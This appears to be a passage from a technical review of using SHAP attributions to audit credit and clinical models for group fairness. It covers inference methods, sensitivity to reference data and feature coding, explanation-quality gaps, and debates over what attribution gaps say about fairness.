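### Explaining the real relation between features and outcomes

In *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026) construct intervals for average absolute and average squared attributions. They apply SHAP to the true average outcome for people with given features, E[*Y* | *X*], instead of to a model's predictions. A fitted model is therefore only an estimate of the function they want to explain.

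Computing SHAP values from a fitted model and averaging their squares or absolute values provably gives a biased estimate. An ordinary interval would work only if the model's error shrank faster than 1/√*n* as the number of people *n* grew, which is generally impossible.

Their solution adds two corrections. For the average squared attribution, each pair of people contributes

$$\hat\phi(X)^2 + 2\hat\phi(X)\bigl[\psi(X,X') - \hat\phi(X)\bigr] + \alpha(X')\bigl[Y' - \hat\mu(X')\bigr]$$

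Here φ̂(*X*) is the estimated attribution for one person, and ψ(*X*, *X*′) is that person's attribution when a second person, *X*′, is the only reference. The middle term corrects errors in the estimated attributions. The last term uses the second person's actual outcome *Y*′ to correct errors in the fitted model μ̂. Its weight α depends partly on how common the second person's features are in SHAP's artificial rows compared with real data.

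Suppose a true attribution is 0.03 but the estimate is 0.05. Squaring the estimate gives 0.0025 instead of 0.0009, an error of 0.0016. With the middle term, the result is 0.0005 on average if the fitted model is accurate. This reduces the error to 0.0004, the square of the original error of 0.02. Because only products of errors remain, the errors in the estimated attributions can shrink much more slowly than 1/√*n*, as long as they shrink faster than *n*^(−1/4). For 10,000 people, 1/√*n* is 0.01 and *n*^(−1/4) is 0.1.

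For the absolute average, Whitehouse and colleagues also replace |φ| with a smooth curve:

$$|\phi|\tanh(\beta|\phi|)$$

With β = 50, an attribution of 0.05 becomes 0.049, while one of 0.001 becomes almost zero. The value of β increases with the sample size, fast enough for the smoothing bias to disappear but slowly enough that the curve doesn't bend too sharply near zero. The resulting intervals provably contain the true absolute average at the stated rate in large samples.

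The proof requires that the artificial combinations of features SHAP creates be possible in the real population. If a feature has no effect at all, the estimated variance goes to zero and the normal approximation fails. For this case, Whitehouse and colleagues suggest setting a minimum variance, which keeps the interval valid but makes it wider than necessary.

Their experiments measure how accurately the method learns individual attributions, not how often the intervals contain the true average. With 20,000 people, the mean squared error was 0.141 for the corrected method and 0.288 for the uncorrected one. Part of this improvement came about because the corrected method used all the data for both stages, while the uncorrected method split the data in half.

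An auditor of a deployed model should not apply these corrections. If the lender's model gives postcode more weight than its real relation to default justifies, the auditor wants to find that error, and the corrections would remove it. The method suits a researcher who wants to know which features really predict default.

### Conditional Shapley importance

*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) explains a model's predictions, as an audit does, but measures each feature's importance across the whole population. A feature's importance is how much learning its value reduces the squared error in guessing the model's prediction, averaged over all orders of learning the features. The importances add up to the variance of the predictions.

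This measure uses conditional removal, so it can assign importance to a feature that the model does not use. In one simulation, the model used the first and third features but not the second, which had a correlation of 0.8 with the first. The second feature's true importance was 1.28 with conditional removal and zero with marginal removal. The conditional interval excluded zero in all 60 simulated datasets, while the marginal interval excluded it in 5% of them.

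To estimate the importance, Gnasso models how the features depend on each other and samples plausible values for the missing ones. Each guess averages only 20 samples, so it has some random error, and squaring that error makes the importance about 5% too high. Gnasso avoids this by splitting the samples into two independent halves, calculating the error of the guess from each half, and multiplying the two errors. The random parts of the two errors are independent, so they average to zero in the product.

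With 500 people and five independent features, between 91% and 96% of the 95% intervals contained the true importance. When the fitted model assumed the wrong form of dependence between two features, the figures for those features were 80% and 88%. When two features had a correlation of 0.9, the intervals for the first became less reliable as the sample grew:

| People | Average standard error | Actual standard deviation of the estimates | Intervals containing the true value |
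|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 76% |
| 1,000 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 62% |
| 2,000 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 46% |

Gnasso attributes this to the difficulty of estimating how nearly identical features depend on each other, and recommends reporting a single importance value for both features or using a bootstrap standard error.

Random error from sampling the orders explains the figures better. The first feature's importance is 8.41 if it comes before its near-duplicate and 0.76 if it comes after, so the estimate depends heavily on how many of the sampled orders put it first. Gnasso used 30 random orders in each of three parts of the data. If everyone in a part shares the same orders, as the published formula suggests, the standard deviation from this source alone is

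$$(8.41 - 0.76)\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{90}} \approx 0.40$$

Adding more people doesn't reduce this uncertainty. Combining it with the average standard errors in the table gives predicted standard deviations of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.43, close to the 0.51, 0.46 and 0.46 that Gnasso observed.

Gnasso's test of the number of orders could not have detected this problem, because it used independent features in a linear model, where the order makes no difference. The remedy would be to sample far more orders or to pair each order with its reverse. Pairing would remove this error completely, because each of the two correlated features would come before the other once in every pair.

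## How reference data, feature coding and explanation quality change the result

Even a narrow interval for an attribution gap can depend on choices that stayed fixed during its computation. The auditor chooses the reference data, the lender chooses how to code features such as age, and some explanation methods describe a model better for one group than for another. Auditing a larger sample of people does not reduce any of these effects.

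### Choosing the reference data

Suppose a lender's model uses two yes/no features, existing debt and irregular income. It predicts a 10% risk of default for anyone without debt, 30% for someone with debt and a regular income, and 70% for someone with debt and an irregular income. In group A, 80% of people have debt and 80% have an irregular income. In group B, the figures are 60% and 20%. The groups are equally large, and the two features are unrelated within each group. The average predicted risk is then 51.6% in group A and 26.8% in group B, a gap of 24.8 percentage points.

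The auditor could use all applicants as reference data. Another reasonable choice is the better-off applicants whom the lender approves, because a rejected applicant may want to know how they differ from the people who succeeded. If the lender approves anyone with a predicted risk below 20%, no approved applicant has debt and 40% have an irregular income. With marginal removal, the two choices give these results:

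| Reference data | Base value | Gap for debt | Gap for irregular income | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 39.2% | 8.0 points | 16.8 points | 24.8 points |
| Approved applicants | 10.0% | 16.0 points | 8.8 points | 24.8 points |

The total is the same, but the larger gap moves from one feature to the other. Irregular income raises the predicted risk only for people with debt. When SHAP takes its reference debt values from approved applicants, who have no debt, irregular income adds nothing until the person's own debt value is included, so SHAP attributes more of the predicted risk to debt.

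With 1,000 people in each group, the Bayesian bootstrap's 95% interval for the debt gap is about 6.4 to 9.6 points with all applicants as reference data and 14.4 to 17.6 points with only approved applicants, so the two intervals don't overlap.

Using only group B as reference data, however, would give the same split as using all applicants. This holds for any model with marginal removal. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (Herren, Hahn and Alcantara, 2022) shows that each attribution averages comparisons with single reference people. Swapping the explained person and the reference person changes only the sign of the attribution, so comparisons within a group cancel when the auditor averages them.

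Let *G* be a feature's average attribution when SHAP explains each person in group A against each person in group B. If a share λ of the reference data comes from group A and the rest from group B, the group attribution is (1 − λ)*G* in group A and −λ*G* in group B. The attribution gap is

$$(1-\lambda)G - (-\lambda G) = G$$

whatever the value of λ. The reference people from each group must be representative of that group. The result no longer holds if the reference data include a third group or favour certain people within a group, as approval does, or if the auditor uses conditional removal.

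An individual's attributions can depend on who is in the reference data. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) describes a model for a moving company that recommends only men who are good lifters. Men make up 90% of applicants, and none of the women are good lifters. For a man who lifts well, SHAP with marginal removal attributes 0.05 to being male and 0.45 to lifting, although the model requires both. The attribution to being male is small because almost everyone in the reference data is male. But if the auditor averages the attributions over all men and over all women, the gap between the two groups is 0.28 for each feature.

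Merrick and Taly also explained why a real model rejected a high-income borrower, using data from the lender Lending Club. When they compared the borrower with all applicants, credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each had an attribution of 0.00. When they compared the borrower only with accepted applicants, the attributions were 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The confidence intervals were no wider than ±0.0007, so sampling error could not account for the difference.

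Reference data that closely match the person can hide the effect of the attribute being audited. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* explained a model's prediction of whether a 74-year-old man would die within 15 years. Age and sex mattered a lot when he was compared with the general population, but when he was compared with other older men, the effect of sex disappeared and physical activity became more important. The paper recommends matching on age and sex, partly because people usually can't change them to lower their risk. Matching makes sense for a patient looking for advice, but it removes the comparison that an auditor checking fairness wants to make.

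Compressing the reference data can also change the result. Some SHAP users use an algorithm called k-means to replace a large reference sample with a few typical people. In their 2026 study of repeated SHAP runs, Hwang and colleagues found that this made the runs agree much more closely with each other, but they often disagreed with the result from the full reference data. For a decision tree trained on credit data, the three most important features differed substantially from the full-data result in 89% of comparisons with k-means, against 6% with random samples of 100 people.

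According to *RelShap* (2026), the choice of reference data doesn't matter as long as they resemble the training data. Approved applicants don't resemble the training data, but it is still sensible to compare applicants with them. The auditor should draw the reference sample instead of accepting one from the lender, because a lender that controls the data can make an unfair model look fair. A lender can also do this by controlling how the model behaves on the artificial rows that SHAP creates. A random sample of the two groups under comparison is a good default, because their proportions don't matter. The auditor should then repeat the calculation with at least one other sample, such as approved applicants, and report the split for each sample.

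### Coding the features

If the reference is a single artificial person, the numbers used to code categories can change the attributions. Chen and colleagues give the example of a linear model that predicts a value 10 lower for men than for otherwise identical women. If every feature of the reference person is zero, a man's attribution for gender is 0 when the data code men as 0, and −10 when they code men as 1. With the average person as the reference, the coding makes no difference. The gap between men's and women's attributions is −10 in every case. Zero is still a poor default because tabular data rarely have a neutral reference point, as *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) points out.

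Grouping values together has larger effects. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) tested different codings of age and race on two US census datasets from Virginia. One has 46,144 people and 8 features for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000. The other has 25,524 people and 16 features for predicting whether someone has public health insurance.

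In the income data, age was divided into bands and an XGBoost model was retrained for each version. Age became more important as the number of bands increased. For some people, its rank among the features changed by as many as 20 places, which was possible with eight features because each category, such as an occupation, had its own yes/no column. Where age had been a person's most important feature, it often fell by three to five places. In one example where the model stayed fixed, dividing age into 12 equal bands moved it from first place to fifth.

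The tests on race compared the categories White, Black, Asian and Other with versions that merged some of them. In the insurance data, putting White and Black people into one category reduced the importance of race almost to zero, although the model had not changed. At least 98% of the explanations with merged categories still gave the model's original yes/no prediction, so checking those predictions would rarely have revealed the change.

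These results concern the ranks and sizes of individual attributions. When many attributions are close together, a small change can move a feature down several places, so an auditor cannot infer from a fall in rank how much the attribution gap between two groups has changed. But feature coding can affect that gap too.

For example, suppose most people in group A are in their twenties and most people in group B are in their forties. If the lender codes age as "under 50" or "50 and over", nearly everyone has the same value, so age has almost no attribution gap. A model trained on these bands may still pick up some of the age difference from years of employment, and the gap appears under that feature instead.

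Coding also determines how many players a feature contributes to the Shapley calculation. Suppose a model adds 30 points to the predicted risk of people who are young and have a late payment, and SHAP explains such a person against someone who is neither. The way the lender codes age changes the split, even though the prediction is the same:

| Coding of age | Attribution of age | Attribution of late payment |
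|---|---|---|
| One column | 15 | 15 |
| Two columns, and the model requires both | 20 | 10 |
| Two columns, and the model requires either one | 10 | 20 |

To correct this, the auditor should have SHAP add and remove all of a feature's columns together. The attributions then stay the same under any recoding that loses no information and leaves the model's predictions unchanged. Adding up the attributions of the separate columns, as Hwang and colleagues do for race, doesn't correct the problem.

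If the lender groups ages before handing over the table, SHAP may explain predictions based on altered ages instead of the applicants' real ones. The auditor can detect this by running the model on the table and comparing the results with the predictions the lender used. The auditor should also keep separate group labels to compare attributions for White and Black applicants even if the lender merges those groups in the model's inputs.

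### Differences in explanation quality between groups

Some explanation methods describe a simpler model instead of the original one. LIME, for example, creates many variations on one person's data, runs the original model on them and fits a linear model to the results. This linear model is called a surrogate, and its fidelity is how closely its predictions match the original model's.

*The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measured whether fidelity differed between groups in four datasets, covering income, law students' bar exam results, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. LIME's accuracy in reproducing the predictions of neural networks was 0.8 to 21.4 percentage points lower for the worst-served group than overall, depending on the dataset. The largest gap was in the bar exam data, with groups defined by race. For logistic regression,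 which a linear surrogate can imitate more easily, the gap was 0.1 to 2.0 points. Training the surrogates to work better for the worst-served people reduced the gaps in some cases but did not eliminate them.

They also proved that the surrogate's gap in average predictions differs from the original model's gap by the difference between the surrogate's average errors in the two groups. If LIME's average predicted risk is 2 points too high in group A and 3 points too low in group B, the surrogate's gap (A minus B) is 5 points too high.

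This error cannot occur with exact SHAP, because its attributions always sum to the prediction minus the base value. Balagopalan and colleagues found no fidelity gaps when SHAP used all the features, but they did find gaps when it used only some of them. Similarly, if an auditor reports only the ten largest attribution gaps, those ten may not add up to the total gap. Adding a row for the combined gap of the remaining features fixes this.

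Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues, in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024), looked for the causes of LIME's fidelity gaps. They simulated 20,000 people in two groups and varied one property of the data at a time:

| Property of the data | Largest fidelity gap between the groups |
|---|---|
| One group makes up a small share of the training data | 1.6 points |
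| The training data omit part of one group's range on a feature | 4.5 points |
| A feature relates to the outcome differently in each group | 27.6 points |
| The model lacks a feature that affects the outcome | 1.6 points |

The 27.6-point gap came from a neural network that did not receive people's group as an input. When the network did receive it, the gap was only 5.9 points. In real income data, however, adding sex as an input to a neural network slightly increased the gap, from 6.7 to 7.8 points, so giving a model the protected attribute does not reliably reduce the gap.

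Mhasawade and colleagues did not test SHAP, but the largest effect they found involves a feature that works differently in each group. A model that learns such a pattern contains interactions, so SHAP's split between features can depend on the reference data, as in the example with debt and irregular income.

An explanation can also add up correctly and still be less useful for one group. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) lists stability, meaning that similar inputs get similar explanations, as a separate quality that can differ between groups. In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) measured the stability of explanations of five language models, as well as how concentrated the attributions were on a few words and whether the words with high attributions affected the prediction.

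One study compared the quality of explanations for texts about men and women across 5,040 combinations of dataset, model, explanation method, measure and random seed. Quality differed significantly by gender in 72.4% of the combinations, and in 54.8% the difference was also at least a fifth of a standard deviation. Among the combinations that used SHAP, 59% met both conditions. The differences persisted in models trained only on balanced pairs of sentences identical except for words such as "he" and "she".

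This evidence is weaker for tables of applicants. In the balanced sentences, the model had to identify the gender, so the words that differed were also the answer. The differences were less common when the model predicted reoffending from COMPAS records written out as text. Still, the results are a good reason to check SHAP's stability separately in each group.

Two papers from 2026 examine other kinds of explanation quality. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* measured how well explanations of text classifiers matched the reasons people gave, and found that training a classifier to match those reasons and ignore demographic information narrowed the differences between groups. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* studied explanations written by large language models. Certain feature values triggered some of the models' errors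 regardless of a person's group, but these values were more common in some groups. An auditor who uses a language model to write up SHAP results should therefore check the text against the numbers for each group.

### Sensitivity checks

Each of these checks changes or tests one part of the calculation. An analyst can also use the equivalence margin to decide whether a change in the result is large enough to matter.

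| Check | Result that would undermine the conclusion |
|---|---|
| Use a second reference sample, such as approved applicants | A feature's gap changes sign, crosses the margin or is no longer the largest |
| Switch between marginal and conditional removal | A gap appears with only one of them, so the conclusion must specify whether the model uses the feature or only something correlated with it |
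| Run the model on the supplied table | The results don't match the predictions that the lender used |
| Have SHAP treat all columns of a feature as one player | The feature's gap changes by more than the margin |
| Retrain the model with finer or coarser bands, if the audit covers how the lender builds models | A feature's gap disappears but the total gap remains, so the model may be getting the same information from other features |
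| Compare each person's prediction with the base value plus their attributions | The average error differs between groups |
| Change the inputs slightly and recompute the attributions | They change much more in one group than in the other |

A failed check does not always invalidate the whole audit. In the example with debt and irregular income, the first check fails, but the auditor can still report the total gap, along with the debt gap against each reference sample and its interval. An average of the two debt gaps would not measure the gap against either sample. But if the supplied table doesn't reproduce the lender's predictions, the auditor should not report any attribution gaps until the lender has explained the mismatch.

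## What a difference in attributions says about fairness

A stable attribution gap with a narrow interval does not establish whether the model is fair. The model can make far more errors in one group than in another with identical attributions, and attributions can differ greatly between groups even when the lender has done nothing wrong.

### Equal attributions with unequal errors

Suppose a lender flags everyone who has moved house in the past two years and nobody else. Half of each group has moved. With 100 people per group, the results might be:

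| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Defaulters flagged | 40 of 50 (80%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| Repayers flagged | 10 of 50 (20%) | 35 of 80 (44%) |
| Group attribution of moving house | 0 | 0 |

SHAP explains the flag, coded as 1 or 0, with all 200 people as reference data. The base value is 0.5, so everyone who has moved gets an attribution of +0.5 and everyone else gets −0.5. These attributions average to zero in both groups, yet a reliable borrower in group B is more than twice as likely to be flagged as one in group A.

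The other summaries of the attributions don't show this either. The absolute average is 0.5 in both groups, and the distributions match, so an inspector trained to guess people's groups from their attributions could do no better than chance. More data wouldn't help, because the 95% interval for the attribution gap narrows from about ±14 percentage points with 100 people per group to ±1.4 points with 10,000, which would only make the auditor more confident that the gap is close to zero. But the difference in false positive rates is already hard to explain by chance with 100 people per group, since its interval runs from about 8 to 39 points.

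SHAP doesn't detect the disparity because it uses only the model and its inputs. If the two groups swapped their repayment records, every attribution would stay the same. In group A, 80% of the people who moved defaulted, compared with 20% of the others. In group B, 30% and 10% did, so moving house is a much weaker warning sign there, but the lender treats it as equally serious. Averaging the attributions over only the people who repaid, as described earlier, recovers the full difference of 24 points, but that requires repayment records.

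Something similar happens with real data. Anderson and Visweswaran (2025), in *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, trained models on three datasets, then retrained them with a penalty for violating error-rate parity. They measured unfairness as the larger of the gaps in true positive and false positive rates between Black people and everyone else. For logistic regression on the COMPAS data, this gap fell from at least 31 points to at most 6.5, while the ranking of features by average absolute SHAP value hardly changed (the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.95). It would have been hard to tell from the rankings alone which model was fairer.

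In more complex models the rankings changed more, and sometimes by different amounts for Black people and others. The correlation for a neural network on the COMPAS data was 0.67. On a dataset of children with fever, another neural network's error-rate gap shrank largely because the share of urinary tract infections it detected fell from 52% to 1%. A model that gave every child the same prediction would be useless, even though its error rates would be equal across groups and its attributions would all be zero.

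### The protected attribute's own attribution

Some researchers look only at the attribution of a protected attribute, such as race or sex. Jain and colleagues treat a negligible average absolute SHAP value for it as equivalent to demographic parity. Mougan and colleagues prove that the equivalence holds for a linear model whose features, including the protected attribute, are all independent of each other, but real features rarely are.

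*A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) reviews 175 articles and concludes that low importance of a protected attribute is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness between groups. It isn't sufficient because a model can still use proxies such as postcode. To see why it isn't necessary, suppose the other features make group B's average predicted risk 10 points higher. A lender that wanted equal averages could subtract 10 points from everyone in group B. Group membership would then have a large attribution gap, and the model would satisfy demographic parity because it used group membership.

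Using the protected attribute can also make predictions more accurate for the disadvantaged group. Deck and colleagues give the example of admission tests, which some students can afford to retake. Suppose two groups are equally able, retakes add an average of 50 points to group A's scores, and each 100 points adds 0.2 to the predicted college grade. A model that uses only the test score predicts grades about 0.1 higher for group A, although the two groups do equally well in college. A model that also uses group membership can correct this. Its attribution gaps (A minus B) are +0.1 for the test score and −0.1 for the group, which sum to zero. An auditor who insisted on a zero attribution for group membership would reject this model, even though it is more accurate.

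### Unequal attributions without an unfair model

If reported income raises women's predicted risk of default, there are at least three possible reasons. Women may really earn less and so be less able to repay. The records may understate what they earn. Or employers may have kept women out of better-paid jobs. SHAP's developers concede, in discussing the credit simulation described earlier, that the attributions cannot distinguish a measurement error from a real difference.

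Past injustice is even harder to identify because it can produce real differences. Women whom employers excluded from well-paid jobs do have lower incomes and may default more often. Repayment records could reveal that the lender understates women's incomes, but they can't show whether those incomes are low for an unjust reason, or whether the lender should bear the cost of correcting the injustice.

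Even experts who accept that a difference exists can change their minds about whether a model should use it. Anderson and Visweswaran report that the developers of UTICalc, a calculator for the risk of urinary tract infection in young children, originally included race because it was associated with infection. Later analysis led to the conclusion that including race built racial bias into the calculator and perpetuated disparities in treatment. An attribution for race would have been the same before and after that analysis, even though the judgement about using race had changed.

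### The case for breaking down a gap

SHAP's developers do not claim that attribution gaps settle whether a model is fair. They argue that a single number, such as the difference in average predictions, encourages people to treat the metric as an opaque standard and hides the value judgements behind it. If actual outcomes differ between groups, someone has to decide which sources of the difference are acceptable. This is easier to discuss for income and late payments separately than for the total difference.

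An auditor can also use a breakdown to decide where to start. A gap that comes mostly from reported income is a reason to check how the lender collects incomes, while a gap from purchase history is a reason to ask why the lender uses purchases at all. The breakdown can also reveal gaps that offset each other, as the two reporting errors did in the credit simulation.

According to SHAP's documentation, a feature's gap can also be easier to detect than the total gap. Suppose one feature has an attribution gap of 2 points, and its attributions have a standard deviation of 5 points within each group. The other features have no gap, but their summed attributions vary independently of the first feature's, with a standard deviation of 20 points. With 500 people per group, the 95% interval is 1.4 to 2.6 points for the feature and −0.6 to 4.6 points for the total. The total is noisier because it includes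 the variation from all the other features. Some of this advantage disappears once the auditor corrects for having examined many features.

Mougan and colleagues make a more ambitious case, based on a distinction between two traditions in political philosophy. Egalitarians such as John Rawls want people to have equal chances to succeed, which machine learning researchers usually translate into equal true positive rates. Writers such as Robert Nozick and Milton Friedman want equal treatment regardless of outcome. Researchers have often measured equal treatment as demographic parity, but Mougan and colleagues object that equal outcomes may require a model to favour members of one group over members of another. They therefore compare distributions of attributions instead. They leave others to decide which of the two ideals policy should follow.

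Their approach has a practical advantage, because true positive rates require outcomes that may never be known. A lender, for example, doesn't learn whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Ferrara, a co-author of the 2023 paper, defended the approach again in 2026, distinguished it from the simpler comparison of average attributions, and argued that the properties of Shapley values provide guarantees for an audit.

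The guarantee covers the distribution of predictions but not errors, as the example of the lender who flags recent movers shows. A defender could reply that this lender treated everyone alike by applying one rule that flagged the same share of each group. A reliable borrower in group B could answer that the rule works well for group A and badly for people like them. More precise attributions would not settle this, because the two sides disagree about whether fairness concerns the rule or its mistakes.

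### The case against judging fairness from attributions

One objection is that attributions are not causal effects. Suppose group B's average income is $10,000 lower than group A's. In the lender's model, this directly adds 2 points to group B's average predicted risk. The lower income also causes more late payments, which add another 3 points. With marginal removal, the attribution gap is 2 points for income and 3 for late payments. These gaps describe the model accurately, but if the groups had equal incomes, and late payments fell as a result, the whole 5-point gap would disappear. Someone who read the 2 points as the effect of income inequality would underestimate that effect by more than half.

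A feature can have a positive attribution even when raising its value would lower the score. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model with one feature, *f*(*x*) = 2 − (*x* − 1)², where *x* has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The average score is 0. A person with *x* = 1 scores 2, so the feature's attribution is +2. That is the highest possible score, and any increase in *x* would lower it.

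The causal effect of race or sex is even harder to define. Deck and colleagues cite an argument by Hu and Kohler-Hausmann that it may make no sense to imagine the same person with only their sex changed. On this view, features shown as effects of sex in a causal diagram are part of what it means socially to be a man or a woman.

Deck and colleagues found that many articles treat reliance on a protected attribute as unfair without explaining why. They cite Binns, who argues that this standard rests on the assumption that group differences come from personal choices rather than structural injustice. An auditor who rejects that assumption may want a lender to take group membership into account. Attributions also cover only a small part of what makes a procedure fair. Deck and colleagues cite six components from the psychologist Gerald Leventhal: consistency, accuracy, ethicality, representativeness,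 suppression of bias and correctability. Explanation methods may help suppress bias, but a rejected applicant who wants a mistake corrected needs a way to appeal.

Kumar and colleagues describe a study by Kaur and colleagues in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP's output represented but still relied on it to decide whether a model was ready for use. In another study, by Passi and Jackson, managers judged a model useful after seeing that some of its most important features matched their business intuitions. Weerts and colleagues found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether predictions were correct. Kumar and colleagues accept that Shapley values might guide an investigation into whether a model has inappropriate biases, but they doubt that the values answer that question directly.

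Neither side disputes that removing a feature can move its influence to a proxy. Penalising the influence of sex in the Adult data, as described earlier, left almost all of the gap in place. Deck and colleagues criticise methods that drop a protected attribute after an explanation shows that a model relies on it, because correlated features can take its place. They also cite Dimanov and colleagues, who showed that someone can deliberately alter a model so that a protected attribute looks less important while the model's decisions become more unequal.

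Which feature gets blamed for a disparity may depend on chance in the training run. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful to the model, stable under retraining and complete (ranking every pair of features) all at once. When two features carry nearly the same information, equally good training runs can produce one model that relies more on the first and another that relies more on the second. A faithful ranking must reverse between these models, so it can't be stable. The only way to avoid this conflict is to call the pair a tie, which makes the ranking incomplete.

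Caraker and colleagues found unstable feature rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. In their example, a credit model uses both income and the ratio of debt to income, and either one could rank first in about half of the retrained versions. They conclude that SHAP-based audits for proxy discrimination are unreliable when features are correlated. They propose averaging the importances over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties.

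This result is a serious problem for a regulator who wants to identify a single discriminatory feature and ban it. It matters less to an auditor of one finished model, because that model's attribution gaps do not depend on the outcome of other training runs. The theorem also concerns rankings by overall importance, not signed gaps between groups. If two models make the same predictions but one relies on income and the other on the debt ratio, the total gap is the same in both. Reporting the combined gap for the two features would remove most of the instability.

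*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* argues that explanations computed after training, without access to a model's inner workings, cannot reliably certify that the model is fair. This applies even to exact SHAP values, because they contain no information about outcomes or about which differences are justified.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Anderson and Visweswaran define disparate treatment as explicitly treating people differently because they belong to a protected group. They define disparate impact as a seemingly neutral rule disproportionately harming such a group.

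The attribution of the protected attribute is relevant to disparate treatment. If it is nonzero with marginal removal, the model uses the attribute directly. If it is zero, the model may still use a proxy, which a lender could have chosen on purpose. Conditional removal and cohort Shapley can give race a nonzero attribution even when the model never receives it, so that result does not show that anyone used race.

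The total gap is closer to disparate impact, but courts usually look at decisions, and we can't infer much about decisions from a gap in average risk without knowing the cut-off. For example, if everyone in group A has a predicted risk of 14% and everyone in group B has 19%, a lender that approves anyone below 20% approves everyone in both groups, while one that approves anyone below 15% approves all of group A and none of group B. The attribution gaps sum to 5 points in both cases. A company can also defend a disparate impact by showing that the practice serves a legitimate business need. That defense depends on evidence about the business and on the available alternatives, though attribution gaps can help identify which practice the company has to defend.

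### The study of undiagnosed Alzheimer's disease

*Fair positive unlabeled learning for predicting undiagnosed Alzheimer’s disease* shows how researchers can read too much into similar attributions. The study used health records from 97,403 patients at the University of California, Los Angeles, to train and test a model for identifying people with undiagnosed Alzheimer’s. To make the model fair, the researchers used estimates of how common the disease is in each racial and ethnic group to assign training labels, and they gave each group its own cut-off for a positive prediction.

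The researchers took the SHAP comparisons described earlier as support for fairness, but those comparisons used only 100 undiagnosed patients from each of four groups, all from one random test set. They compared the absolute SHAP values of the 20 most important features between non-Hispanic White patients and each of the other three groups, using Mann–Whitney tests with a Bonferroni correction. Three features differed significantly: cancer screening, length of the patient's record, and "other immunological findings". To test the correlations, they shuffled the group labels 1,000 times and got p-values of 0.84 for African American patients, 0.43 for Hispanic patients and 0.20 for East Asian patients.

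The tests could have missed substantial differences. With 100 patients per group and a correction for 60 comparisons, a Mann–Whitney test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. The test also compares ranks instead of averages. If a rare diagnosis has a large effect on the predictions for patients who have it, the groups' averages can differ considerably while their ranks are nearly the same.

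It is also unclear why similar attributions would be desirable here. The researchers rejected demographic parity because the disease is not equally common in all groups, citing estimates of 10% for White, 18.6% for African American, 14% for Hispanic and 7.4% for East Asian people over 65. A model that reflected such differences would usually have different average attributions across groups. And the SHAP values explain the score, so they cannot reveal any effect of the separate cut-offs, the procedure's most explicit use of race.

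The study has much better evidence in its separate fairness metrics, which average over 1,000 random splits of the data. These are the differences from non-Hispanic White patients, in percentage points, with 95% intervals:

| Group | Sensitivity | Precision | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 0 (−12 to 12) | −1 (−13 to 8) | −1 (−5 to 1) |
| Hispanic | −3 (−13 to 7) | −4 (−13 to 6) | −1 (−3 to 1) |
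| East Asian | −3 (−13 to 8) | −3 (−12 to 7) | −1 (−3 to 1) |

Sensitivity is the true positive rate, precision is the positive predictive value, and specificity is the share of healthy people the model correctly classifies as healthy. The differences are small on average. In a standard supervised model trained on the same features, sensitivity differed by 6 or 7 points. But the intervals allow sensitivity gaps of up to 13 points, so whether the model passes depends on the equivalence margin.

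The metrics also have a weakness, which the researchers partly acknowledge. Nobody knows which patients have undiagnosed Alzheimer's disease, so the study counted patients as cases if their records contained related evidence, such as dementia medication or a code for memory loss, and counted everyone else as healthy. If doctors overlook memory problems more often in one group, the overlooked patients count as healthy, and the model is scored as correct when it misses them. Four of the 20 most important features also overlap with the codes that define a case, so the model is partly predicting its own inputs. When the researchers stopped counting memory loss as evidence, sensitivity fell from 77–81% to 59–68%.

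They also changed patients' recorded race, left everything else the same and recalculated the predictions with the original cut-offs. Sensitivity changed by at most 3 points, compared with as much as 10 points in the simpler models. This result is better evidence than the SHAP comparison that the score depends little on recorded race. The SHAP comparison shows only that, in one sample of 400 patients, most of the important features did not differ greatly between groups in how strongly they typically affected the score.

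### A hypertension study with error rates

In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Predicting Early Onset Hypertension in the US*, Wu, Kim and colleagues (2026) reported error rates by group alongside SHAP summaries and did not use similar attributions as evidence of fairness. They trained an XGBoost model on survey data from 9,850 adults aged 55 or under, of whom 1,647 had hypertension. In the test set, the model detected 419 of 494 cases (85%) but also flagged 1,060 of 2,461 people without hypertension (43%). Compared with its results for White people, the model's true positive rate was 11 points higher for Hispanic people and 8 points higher for Asian people, and its performance was modestly lower for African American people.

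In the SHAP summaries, being African American was a more important predictor for African American people than for others. Wu and colleagues suggest that this probably reflects exposures such as neighbourhood disadvantage, chronic stress and poor access to care, not inherent biological differences. But much of the pattern could arise simply because African American people are a minority in the reference data. Suppose they make up 13% of it, roughly their share of the survey population, and the model adds the same amount *w* to each African American person's risk. With marginal removal, an African American person's attribution is 0.87*w* and everyone else's is −0.13*w*, so the absolute value is almost seven times as large for African American people. The signed attribution gap is *w*, whatever the size of the group.

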